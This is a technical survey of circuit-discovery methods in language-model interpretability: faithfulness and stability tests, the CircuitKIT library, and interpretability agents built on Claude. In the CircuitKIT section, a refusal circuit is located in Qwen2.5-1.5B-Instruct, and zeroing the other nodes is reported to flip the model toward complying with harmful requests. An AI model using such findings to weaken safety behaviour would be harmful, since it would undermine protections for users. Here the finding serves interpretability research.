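The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. They repeat this thousands of times to measure how much removing an irrelevant edge typically changes the score. An edge of the original circuit counts as necessary if removing it changes the score more than removing at least 90% of the irrelevant edges does.

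They applied the tests to the circuits from the ACDC experiments:

| Test | Both compiled circuits | Induction | Docstring | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |

IOI and Greater-Than, the only two circuits tested from GPT-2 Small, failed every test. The induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller transformers. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass here, because a circuit passes whenever the test detects no significant discrepancy, and the team did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss one.

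The circuits did better on more lenient tests. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about 50% from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. ACDC returned only about a quarter of the edges in the manual Greater-Than circuit, but some of the edges it left out may not have belonged there.

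Removing a circuit and measuring the damage was a poor test by itself. On IOI and Greater-Than, replacing values throughout the model with corrupted ones did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This effect disappeared when zeros were used instead of corrupted values.

### Circuits that serve every task

Removing a circuit may also make a model fail because the model needs those parts for everything it does. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by measuring how consistent and specific circuits are. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter on most prompts for a task, and specific if removing it harms that task more than others.

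The experiments used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, MIB's multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and challenge versions of ARC. EAP-IG and RelP were used to find circuits on 1,000 prompts per task, and accuracy was measured on 200 others. In one set of experiments, the nodes were attention heads and MLP layers, 234 to 1,188 per model. In the other, they were individual MLP neurons, 229,376 to 350,208 per model.

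The main experiment had four steps:

1. For each prompt i, keep the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution scores. Call this set C_i.
2. Collect the nodes that appear in at least half of these sets. They form the task circuit S.
3. Measure consistency as reuse, the average over all prompts of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|. If each C_i has 20 nodes and an average of 17 are in S, reuse is 85%.
4. Set every node in S to zero and measure accuracy. Do the same with a random set of other nodes, matched in number and type.

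The fourth step gives the circuit's necessity:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the full model

To test specificity, Li and Subramani also ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the fall in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average fall from ablating another task's. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating another task's circuit lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is 5 points.

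| Nodes and method | Reuse (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (mean, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent but hardly specific. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit harmed a task almost as much as removing its own. Neuron circuits were specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. The pattern held when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for the larger units and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons. Some tasks were exceptions. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI, for example, left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

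MLP layers explain much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. One of the three shared heads attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani also removed the shared parts and the task-specific parts separately, using only components that appeared on every prompt. The shared parts mattered more for every task except addition. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

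The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The study measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of attention heads and MLP layers had an overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

Li and Subramani conclude that heads and MLP layers are too coarse to isolate what is specific to a task, and that neurons are too fine to describe the task in general. Sparse autoencoder features did not solve the problem in Gemma 2 2B, the only model where they were tested, because feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Li and Subramani also consider that the overlap between circuits for different tasks may be real, since a model could reuse general-purpose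 operations for many behaviours.

These experiments are weaker evidence that circuits lack specificity than they appear. Removing a node cuts all its connections, so two tasks that use the same MLP layer through different edges look identical in this test. The low reuse of neurons also depends on how many neurons are counted as part of a circuit. Ten per cent of the neurons is more than 22,000 per prompt, while Arora and colleagues needed about 200 for subject–verb agreement. Many of the neurons on each list may therefore have little effect and vary by chance. However, reuse was far lower for neurons than for heads and MLP layers at every circuit size the researchers tried, down to 1%. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters or tasks that require several steps.

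### Running the search again on resampled prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate made from a sample of prompts. A different sample could give a different circuit, just as polling different people could give a slightly different result, but circuits are usually reported without the margin of error that polls include.

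The team first patched every edge of GPT-2 Small exactly, one prompt at a time. They measured how much an edge's effect varied across prompts using the coefficient of variation, σ / |μ|, where μ is the mean effect and σ is the standard deviation. It was often about 0.5, so an edge's importance depends considerably on the prompt. For EAP's estimates of the same effects, it often exceeded 1, so the approximation adds variation of its own.

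They then tested whether this variation changes the circuit. They bootstrapped each dataset 100 times, drawing prompts at random with replacement to make new datasets of the same size, and searched for a circuit with each. In other runs they generated fresh prompts or paraphrased the old ones. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both (the Jaccard index), so two 20-edge circuits that share 14 edges score 14/26 = 0.54. Error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

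| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Fresh prompts | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuit more than replacing them did. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample omits about 37% of the original prompts on average and repeats others, so it contains less information than a fresh dataset of the same size. The errors are also hard to compare because the team did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. Circuits in the Llama models varied more than those in GPT-2 Small, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to apply the methods to larger models.

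Changing the settings had an even larger effect. The researchers ran seven configurations of EAP and its variants on the instruction-tuned Llama model and compared each resulting circuit with the most typical of the seven. For Greater-Than, six of the seven circuits had nearly the same error (0.19 or 0.20), but their overlap with the typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1, so the error could not be used to decide which circuit to trust.

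Results on the other tasks are less informative. The IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Because they don't reproduce the model's behaviour, their instability is weak evidence about whether faithful circuits would be stable. The experiments covered only EAP and related methods, though Méloux and colleagues argue that any method that averages scores over prompts and then applies a cut-off will amplify small fluctuations.

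They recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and they tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Because this measure counts all edges equally, a circuit with a stable core could score below 0.8 if its other edges vary between samples.

### How the dataset shapes the circuit

Resampling keeps the task definition fixed, but researchers also choose which prompts count as examples of the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that a search can merge two mechanisms into one circuit without the faithfulness score showing it.

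They deliberately mixed prompts from different tasks, including addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then has to identify what box D contains. They ran EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured faithfulness on the same scale as MIB, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
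|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit could not do entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit was nearly useless for addition, so the model handles the two tasks differently. The circuit found using mixed data from both tasks still scored well on each. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who thought the data represented one task would have seen a faithful circuit and tried to explain it as one mechanism.

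Researchers could accidentally mix prompts that may need different circuits within one task, though they wouldn't do so with tasks as different as addition and entity binding. The team wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, in GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit performed worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the margin of error from the choice of test prompts.

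Both circuits transferred in 43 of the 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. When only one circuit transfers, one mechanism may contain the other. The seven pairs in which neither transferred, all from IOI and entity binding, are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. In Qwen2.5 7B, faithfulness fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when a circuit found on questions about the first item in a list was tested on questions about the eighth.

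The margin of error in this test does not cover noise in the circuit search. Splitting one variant's discovery prompts in half and running the search on each half would show how much two circuits differ when the task is the same.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. For each prompt, their program lists the edges that account for 99% of the total attribution. It compresses each list to 20 numbers and clusters the prompts whose lists are similar. It then runs an existing discovery method on each cluster, which gives one circuit per cluster.

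When prompts from different tasks were mixed, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. Within tasks, the program largely separated the variants in the seven clearest pairs. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits each worked mainly on one variant. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The researchers set the number of clusters to the known number of variants in these tests, which someone with an unfamiliar dataset could not do. They present the clusters as hypotheses that still need checking.

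### Several perfect circuits in one small network

The experiments so far use methods that can miss the best circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying networks small enough to check every possible circuit. It examines whether an explanation is identifiable, a statistical term that here means only one explanation meets the criteria.

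Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The team deleted different combinations of nodes and edges and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer on all the test data.

They then tried to explain each circuit as a series of logic gates. XOR can be built in several ways, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". For each circuit, they listed every way of interpreting the neurons as gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 536 interpretations per circuit on average and about 45,500 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for each. This did not single out one explanation either, because they found perfect matches for both algorithms, in 159 different places altogether.

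When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on more logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. The team also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

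These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. Some of the 85 circuits may differ by only one connection, and XOR has just four input combinations, so many circuits can get all of them right. A language model has to handle far more varied input, and the experiment with several functions suggests that harder demands leave fewer explanations. Even so, the result shows that perfect performance on a task is not enough to identify one circuit. The team argues that choosing the smallest circuit would not solve this, because a quite different explanation could be only one node larger.

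Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that any explanation that works is enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a model, but not for someone who wants to know how it actually reaches its answer.

### Noisy tools or no single circuit

This instability could arise because the tools give noisy estimates of one real circuit, or because the model has no single circuit for the behaviour. There is good evidence that both happen, but not enough to say which matters more in large models.

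Noise clearly causes some of the differences between the circuits found, since EAP's scores vary more between prompts than the exact effects do. But noise cannot explain the XOR result, because the team checked every circuit without estimating anything. The backup heads in IOI also suggest that language models sometimes have more than one route to an answer. Rai and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues, who found several circuits with little overlap for the same task.

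More prompts would help separate the two explanations. If an edge's effects have a coefficient of variation of 0.5, the relative uncertainty in their average is 0.5/√n, or 5% with 100 prompts and 0.5% with 10,000. For EAP scores with a coefficient of 1, it would be 10% and 1%. Researchers could use exact patching on increasingly large datasets. If the overlap between circuits from repeated runs approached 1, sampling noise would have caused most of the instability. If the overlap rose only after switching from EAP to exact patching, the approximation would be the more likely cause. Méloux and colleagues leave separating the two explanations to future work.

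A stable result would still not prove that the model has one circuit. A method that averages over enough prompts will find the same circuit every time, even if that circuit merges two mechanisms. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the circuit works on individual prompts and that circuits from different groups of prompts transfer to one another. They could also search for a second faithful circuit that shares few edges with the first. The reset networks in the ACDC study test only for false circuits, so they don't address this problem.

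The most direct check on the tools would use models with a known circuit, such as those in InterpBench. If a method found very different circuits in such a model when the prompts were resampled, the method would be mainly at fault. If it was stable there but not on ordinary language models, the case that ordinary models use several mechanisms would be stronger, although the InterpBench models are much smaller and simpler than the models researchers want to explain.

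## CircuitKIT: one library for the whole workflow

Circuits from different search methods are hard to compare because most methods come as separate programs, each with its own file formats and a fixed choice of ablation. CircuitKIT, which Lexsi Labs released in July 2026, tries to connect discovery, evaluation and practical use in one library. It reads and changes models' activations through TransformerLens, an older library that Conmy and colleagues also used for ACDC.

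### Access to the inside of a model

Every method so far must read or replace activations while a model runs, but ordinary software for running models returns only the output. TransformerLens gives each internal value a name. For example, `blocks.0.hook_in` is the residual stream as it enters the first layer, and `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` is that layer's attention pattern. A user can save all these values with one command, or attach a function to a name to change its value before the model continues. An activation patching experiment takes a few lines of code. Neel Nanda created TransformerLens after he left Anthropic, because he found very little open-source software for examining model internals.

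Earlier versions of TransformerLens used their own implementation of a transformer, and developers had to fit every new type of model into it. Code written for one model therefore worked on the others, but adding a model took a lot of work, and any difference from the original could cause errors. Version 3.0, which came out on 17 April 2026, runs the original code from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and uses an adapter to match each model's parts to the standard names (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). It supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out.

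The new version also leaves the model's weights as they are, whereas the old one rescaled and centred some of them by default. The TransformerLens migration guide tells users to turn this processing back on if their analysis depends on it, for instance to calculate each component's direct effect on the logits. Larson, who became the main maintainer in February 2026, says the new version does not yet have a settled way to split large models across several GPUs or to load them with reduced precision.

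NNsight is designed for models that don't fit on a researcher's computer. The user writes ordinary Python code that reads or changes internal values, and NNsight runs each instruction at the right point in the model's calculation. Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, call the structure behind this an intervention graph. The graph separates the description of an experiment from the machine that runs it, so the same code can run locally or, with `remote=True`, on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF).

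NDIF keeps large open models loaded on shared GPUs, so many users can run short experiments on the same copy. Northeastern University developed it with the operators of Delta, a publicly funded supercomputer in Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free for research and teaching but requires a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can install NNsight on their own hardware, and a website called Workbench lets users run some experiments without coding. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that NDIF runs interventions much faster than Petals, another system for using large models remotely, because it transfers less data.

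A newer tool, vLLM-Lens, also targets very large open models. Its announcement, *vllm lens*, claims that it is 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives on a single GPU but less flexible, and that a planned version of NNsight will close the gap.

TransformerLens and NNsight leave the user to supply the prompts, write or find a search algorithm, decide how to score the circuit and work out what to do with it. Other libraries cover some of these steps. AutoCircuit combines search methods with patching tests, but only for a fixed set of tasks on models about the size of GPT-2. MIB includes larger models, but its tasks are also fixed.

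### Thirteen methods, one file format

CircuitKIT saves the result of every search in the same format. Each file contains the component scores, the task, the model, the algorithm and its settings. Because the evaluation and application tools read this format, a user can switch from EAP to IBCircuit by changing one word.

The library includes thirteen discovery algorithms. Seth and colleagues mark six as stable (EAP, EAP-IG, EAP-GP, ACDC, IBCircuit and contextual decomposition, or CD-T), meaning they have tested them on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They have checked the other seven, including RelP, only on IOI in GPT-2. EAP-IG is the recommended default. Nodes can be whole attention heads and MLP layers, or single neurons and single dimensions of a head's output, but ACDC works only with whole components.

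Six diagnostics test the resulting circuit:

- Patching runs everything outside the circuit on the corrupted prompt and measures how much of the behaviour remains.
- Ablation does the same with zeros or averages in place of the corrupted values.
- Stability measures how much circuits from different samples of prompts overlap.
- Robustness repeats the patching test with reworded or otherwise altered prompts.
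- Baseline comparison checks whether the circuit beats random components, or those with the largest weights, at the same size.
- Generalization tests the circuit on a related task.

Patching and ablation scores use the same kind of scale as MIB, where 0 is the model's score on corrupted prompts and 1 is its score on clean ones. The library reports both because, as Miller and colleagues showed, the choice of ablation can change which method looks best.

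CircuitKIT has seven applications. One removes unimportant components (pruning), one stores them with less precision (quantization), and one trains only the important ones (selective fine-tuning). The other four edit stored facts, steer the model's output, repair a pruned model with a little extra training, and try to detect made-up answers. CircuitKIT does not label the components or explain how they work together, so users still have to interpret the circuit themselves.

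Lexsi Labs, the AI research laboratory of the technology company Aurionpro, limits how others can use the library. Research, teaching, evaluation and auditing are free, but commercial use, such as pruning the model in a company's own product, needs a separate paid licence. The library's licence also forbids using it to weaken the safety behaviour of deployed models. Anyone can read the code, but Seth and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions make it source-available, not open source.

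### Making prompt pairs from ordinary data

Most of the algorithms need a corrupted version of every prompt. IOI prompts come from templates, so changing a name produces one, but someone who starts with a spreadsheet of questions and answers has only clean prompts. Seth and colleagues consider this the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

The two prompts also need the same number of tokens, because attribution methods subtract one prompt's activations from the other's at each position. Suppose a model treats "France" as one token but splits "Kazakhstan" into three. The word "is" would be token 5 in "The capital of France is" and token 7 in "The capital of Kazakhstan is". At position 5, EAP would compare the activation for "is" with the activation for a fragment of "Kazakhstan", and the difference would be useless for studying how the model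 retrieves capitals.

With CircuitKIT, the user writes a template such as "The capital of {country} is", where the word in brackets is the name of a column in the data. The library fills in the template for each row, does the same for the corrupted version, and by default drops any pair whose prompts differ in length. It can also grade a dataset from Hugging Face before the search begins. It runs eight checks, including whether each answer is a single token, whether the model usually gets it right, and whether the logit difference is large enough to measure. It then rates the dataset green, yellow if the data may give a noisy circuit, or red if the data is unsuitable.

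If the data contains no corrupted prompts, the library can generate them, mainly by replacing a name with another of the same type, replacing a word with another of the same part of speech, or reversing who does what to whom in a sentence. It can also paraphrase a prompt or add an irrelevant sentence, but these changes leave the answer the same, so they are useful for the robustness test and not for discovery. Users can also choose IBCircuit or CD-T, which need only clean prompts.

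These checks can reject a badly formed pair, but they don't show whether the pair isolates the behaviour the user wants to study. For example, replacing "France" with "Italy" hides the components that detect a question about capitals. Finding those would require replacing "capital" with a word like "language". The generators may also find nothing to change in instructions or safety-related prompts, and Seth and colleagues recommend that users write their own corrupted prompts in those cases. For several safety datasets, they have not yet confirmed that generated pairs work well.

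They tested the process on a 334-row file of harmful and harmless requests, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. To find the circuit for refusing, they used the harmful requests as clean prompts and the harmless ones as corrupted prompts. The length filter kept 265 pairs and dropped 69. The circuit EAP-IG found had 256 of the model's 364 nodes and a patching score of 0.85. Since the corrupted prompts came from the file, this experiment tests the pairing and filtering but not the generators.

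Setting the other 108 nodes to zero gave the opposite result. On harmful requests, the logit difference in favour of refusing fell to −1.55, lower than on harmless ones, so the remaining circuit favoured complying. A scale that cut off scores below 0 would have hidden this reversal. The reversal also shows that keeping the components identified for a safety behaviour may not preserve that behaviour.

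### The comparison on IOI

Seth and colleagues ran the six stable algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 Small. They measured patching and ablation scores and counted how many of 15 heads from the 26-head manual circuit were among each algorithm's 15 highest-scoring nodes. The times include discovery and the two tests.

| Method | Patching | Ablation | Manual heads in the top 15 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
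| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 (60%) | 66 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 (60%) | 87 seconds |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 (67%) | 140 seconds |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 (33%) | 63 seconds |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 (13%) | 3,322 seconds |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 seconds |

ACDC took about 50 times as long as EAP and scored far lower, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. ACDC keeps however many edges pass its test, whereas this experiment required a fixed number of nodes, so the library had to convert the edges into nodes. Seth and colleagues attribute the low scores to this conversion rather than to the search itself. ACDC did much better on IOI in Conmy and colleagues' study, which supports that explanation. The run time is more informative because ACDC is well known to need a separate pass for each edge.

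CD-T scored high on both tests, although none of its top 15 nodes were heads from the manual circuit. Twelve of the 15 were MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues had left mostly unexplained in their manual study. Seth and colleagues conclude that a circuit can be faithful without matching the published one, so a tool should report both measures. Hanna and colleagues suggest that overlap with a manual circuit is closer to a test of completeness than of faithfulness.

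However, the two results for CD-T describe different sets of nodes. The overlap was measured on only the 15 highest-ranked nodes, while the patching and ablation scores come from a circuit with about 70% of all nodes (roughly 109 of 156). The manual heads could easily be among the circuit's other 94 nodes. The experiment therefore shows that CD-T ranks components differently from the manual study, but not that GPT-2 Small can do the task without the manual heads.

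### High scores for very large circuits

The circuits in the discovery experiments all keep about 70% of the model's units, because the library removes the 30% with the lowest scores. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit has 371 of 528 nodes, or 825,754 of 1,179,648 units at the finer level. A patching score of 1.00 means that corrupting the removed 30% does not change the average logit difference. This can help someone decide which parts are safe to ignore, but they would still have to explain how the other 70% works.

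Researchers who want to understand a behaviour usually look for much smaller circuits. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias, searches for the smallest circuit that recovers at least 80% of the model's performance. It starts with 10,000 edges, less than 1% of the edges in its models. Rai and colleagues kept 5% of the edges, and 17 of their 59 EAP circuits then had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the task used to find them, including four that scored zero or less. Shares of nodes and edges are not directly comparable, but a circuit with 70% of the nodes would contain very roughly half of the edges (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), about ten times the share that Rai and colleagues kept.

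CircuitKIT's test across models shows that circuits with similar patching scores can have very different ablation scores. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on IOI and Greater-Than in six models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, changing only the model name. All twelve circuits had patching scores of at least 0.91, which is good evidence that the software works on different architectures. But the ablation scores ranged from 0.24 for Gemma-2-2B on IOI to 1.00 for Phi-2 on the same task, even though both circuits had patching scores of 0.98 or more.

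Comparing the circuits with random ones better shows how much the search contributes. For Gemma-2-2B on IOI, the circuit scored only 1.2 times as high as a random selection of the same size. For Llama-3.2-1B, the ratio was 7.2. In seven of the twelve cases, the random selection scored zero or less, so the choice of components clearly mattered.

Stability scores also need a comparison with chance. The average overlap between circuits from three samples of prompts was between 0.80 and 0.92 on the Jaccard index. But two random selections of 70% of the nodes would already have an expected overlap of about

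0.7² / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.91 = 0.54

With 5% of the nodes, the same calculation gives 0.03. CircuitKIT's circuits are more stable than chance would predict, but an overlap of 0.8 is less impressive for circuits this large than for small ones. Three samples are also far fewer than the 100 Méloux and colleagues recommend.

### Whether a faithful circuit is useful

If a circuit contains the components that matter for a task, removing the others should not hurt the model's performance on that task much. Seth and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They removed 30% of the attention heads and MLP blocks, choosing them by circuit scores, by standard pruning criteria or at random. The table gives accuracy and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Before pruning, accuracy was 75.5% and perplexity was 11.05.

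| How the components were chosen | Share of accuracy kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor (estimated effect on the training loss) | 102.7% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% | 56 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 36 |
| Random | 51.9% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | 50.2% | 1,407 |
| Magnitude (size of the weights) | 50.1% | 3,335 |
| Wanda (another pruning criterion) | 50.1% | 13,000 |

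Keeping 50% of the accuracy means getting only about 38% of the questions right, which is worse than guessing. Pruning with CD-T therefore left the model as useless on this task as random pruning did. EAP-IG, the library's default for discovery, was only slightly better, although it did the least damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. IBCircuit came close to Taylor, the best method in the table, which doesn't use circuit discovery.

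Selections that were more faithful by patching score tended to keep less accuracy after pruning. Across ten ways of choosing components, the rank correlation between patching score and accuracy kept was −0.78 (p = 0.010). Choosing components by the size of their weights gave a high patching score but ruined the model. This method uses no information about the task, so its high score is further evidence that the patching test is too lenient at this size.

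The mismatch may arise partly because a patched component still supplies whatever the two prompts have in common, whereas pruning removes that too. The ablation test is closer to pruning in this respect, but Seth and colleagues found that patching and ablation scores did not agree in the pruning experiment, with a correlation of −0.22.

The negative correlation comes from one model and one task, and Seth and colleagues report that its sign changes between tasks in their larger study. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, provides more favourable evidence for attribution. Two attribution methods and a combination of them were far more accurate at identifying neurons that a model can do without than selection by activation, weight size or chance. These results concern individual neurons and general language ability, so they don't contradict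 the BoolQ experiment, but they suggest that the value of attribution depends on the units and the goal.

Quantization gave a different result. Seth and colleagues stored most weights with only 3 bits and used each selection method to decide which components would keep higher precision. Patching scores did not significantly predict how much accuracy remained (correlation 0.23, p = 0.55), but ablation scores did (0.73, p = 0.031). Seth and colleagues argue that zeroing a component resembles the damage from quantization more closely than patching does. The correlations cover only nine selection methods, so this explanation needs further testing.

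For fine-tuning, the choice of components made no measurable difference. The team trained the model on 500 BoolQ questions but allowed only 30% of the components to change. With components chosen by IBCircuit, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 69.7%, compared with 66.7% for a random choice of the same size. This was the largest advantage for any circuit, but it is well within the margin of error, which is about 5 percentage points either way for an accuracy near 70% on 300 test questions. Across 16 combinations of selection method and model, accuracy averaged 0.1 percentage points lower with circuits than with random choices.

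Training only part of the model helped preserve its general language ability. In the Llama runs, perplexity was 12.0 to 14.1 after training circuit components, 11.7 to 13.9 after training random components, and 14.2 to 22.0 after training the whole model. The benefit came from freezing 70% of the components, regardless of which ones were frozen.

### Limits of the evidence and the software

Apart from the stability test, these experiments used a single random seed for each setting, so a run with another seed could select different components and change the order of the methods in the pruning table. Seth and colleagues present experiments for only three of the seven applications. All the results come from the library's own developers, and independent users have not yet repeated the comparisons.

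CircuitKIT 1.0.0 also depends on the older 2.x series of TransformerLens, and support for version 3 is still planned. The old way of loading models still works in version 3, but the next major version will remove it, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*. Discovery works on any model that TransformerLens 2 can load. Changing a model also requires the library to be configured for where that architecture stores its weights. The developers have fully configured this for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and only partly tested it on others. Very large models also remain difficult for some of the algorithms, since IBCircuit's memory use grows with model size.

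CircuitKIT has an optional seventh diagnostic that could address the problem of relying on a single run. It repeats the search with different seeds, applies the same intervention each time and measures how much the effect varies. Seth and colleagues have not yet used it at scale, so they cannot say whether a circuit that is stable across runs is also a more reliable basis for changing a model.

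## Language-model agents that run the analysis

CircuitKIT users have to work out for themselves what the components of a circuit do. The labelling pipelines automate part of that work, but in most of them a person chooses the experiments in advance and the language model only describes the results. An interpretability agent also chooses the experiments. It proposes an explanation, picks a test that could refute it, and uses the result to revise the explanation. Some agents already do this to label single features. In 2026, researchers extended the approach to whole circuits and to networks' raw weights.

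Suppose an attention head attends from the last word of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" back to "Mary". The head might attend to the person who is not acting, or to the recipient of a gift. The original prompts fit both explanations because they all involve giving. An agent can write a new prompt, "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", and check whether the head attends to "Michael". If it does, the explanation about gifts is too narrow.

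### One run of an agent

That prompt comes from an agent that Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent does not search for circuits. A person gives it a model, 20 prompts for a task, the token position to study and the components of a known circuit, and the agent explains one component at a time. It has four tools:

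- The token tool numbers the tokens in a prompt, so that the agent can refer to the right position.
- The attention tool lists how strongly a head attends to each earlier token.
- The logit lens converts a component's output, or any other internal vector h, into next-token probabilities with the model's own final steps: p = softmax(W_U · LN(h)). LN is the last normalization and W_U is the matrix that produces the logits.
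- The patching tool runs activation patching on the component and reports how the output probabilities change.

A run then has five steps:

1. A program applies the attention tool and the logit lens to 10 of the prompts and adds the results to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent analyses the results and writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It chooses the next experiments, gives a reason for each and writes any new prompts it needs.
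4. The program runs the experiments and returns the results, and the agent goes back to step 2.
5. When the agent considers one hypothesis well enough supported, it stops and writes a short description of the component with the main evidence.

The instructions require some patching, because attention patterns alone cannot show that a component affects the output. The agent must also try other prompts if a patch changes nothing, because the two used in the patch may have given the component the same information.

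On IOI, the agent also tested one sentence in which both people act and another about a company and a client instead of two people. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Once it has described every component, Claude uses the descriptions to group components by function, separately for each token position and without further experiments. It outputs a list of the groups with a description of each.

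### Agreement with human explanations

Haklay and colleagues compared the output with published human analyses of six tasks. Two of these were IOI, one in GPT-2 Small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four were Greater-Than, completing acronyms, naming the colours of objects and tracking which object is in which box. The circuits ranged from 8 to 64 attention heads.

For the main measure, GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to the closest human one. The team also compared the groups directly. If people grouped five heads as {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and the agent grouped them as {A, B} and {C, D, E}, the best pairing of groups places four of the five heads correctly, for a score of 80%.

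The team calls the agent's results competitive with the human analyses, although the agent did not match them consistently. The first measure is fairly lenient because GPT-5 had only two to seven human descriptions to choose from. Greater-Than had only two, so a vague explanation could easily count as a match.

Choosing its own experiments also did not make the agent's final answers measurably more accurate on these tasks. Overall, the agent did no better than a much simpler one-shot system, in which a program ran all the tools on 10 prompts with randomly chosen patching prompts, and Claude read the results once and wrote its descriptions.

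### Why the comparison can mislead

Some disagreements may be due to errors in the human answers. An earlier study had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show it attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Whether that is enough to justify the label depends partly on how the label is defined. In the box-tracking task, both systems also found heads whose behaviour did not consistently fit the roles people had assigned them.

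A comparison of final answers also leaves out how a system reached them. The agent tested its explanations on new kinds of prompts and revised them, which the one-shot system could not do, but the scoring did not count this. Haklay and colleagues consider the ability to revise a key advantage of the agent. Their scores provide no evidence that revising led to better explanations here, though the human answers may be too coarse to reveal a difference.

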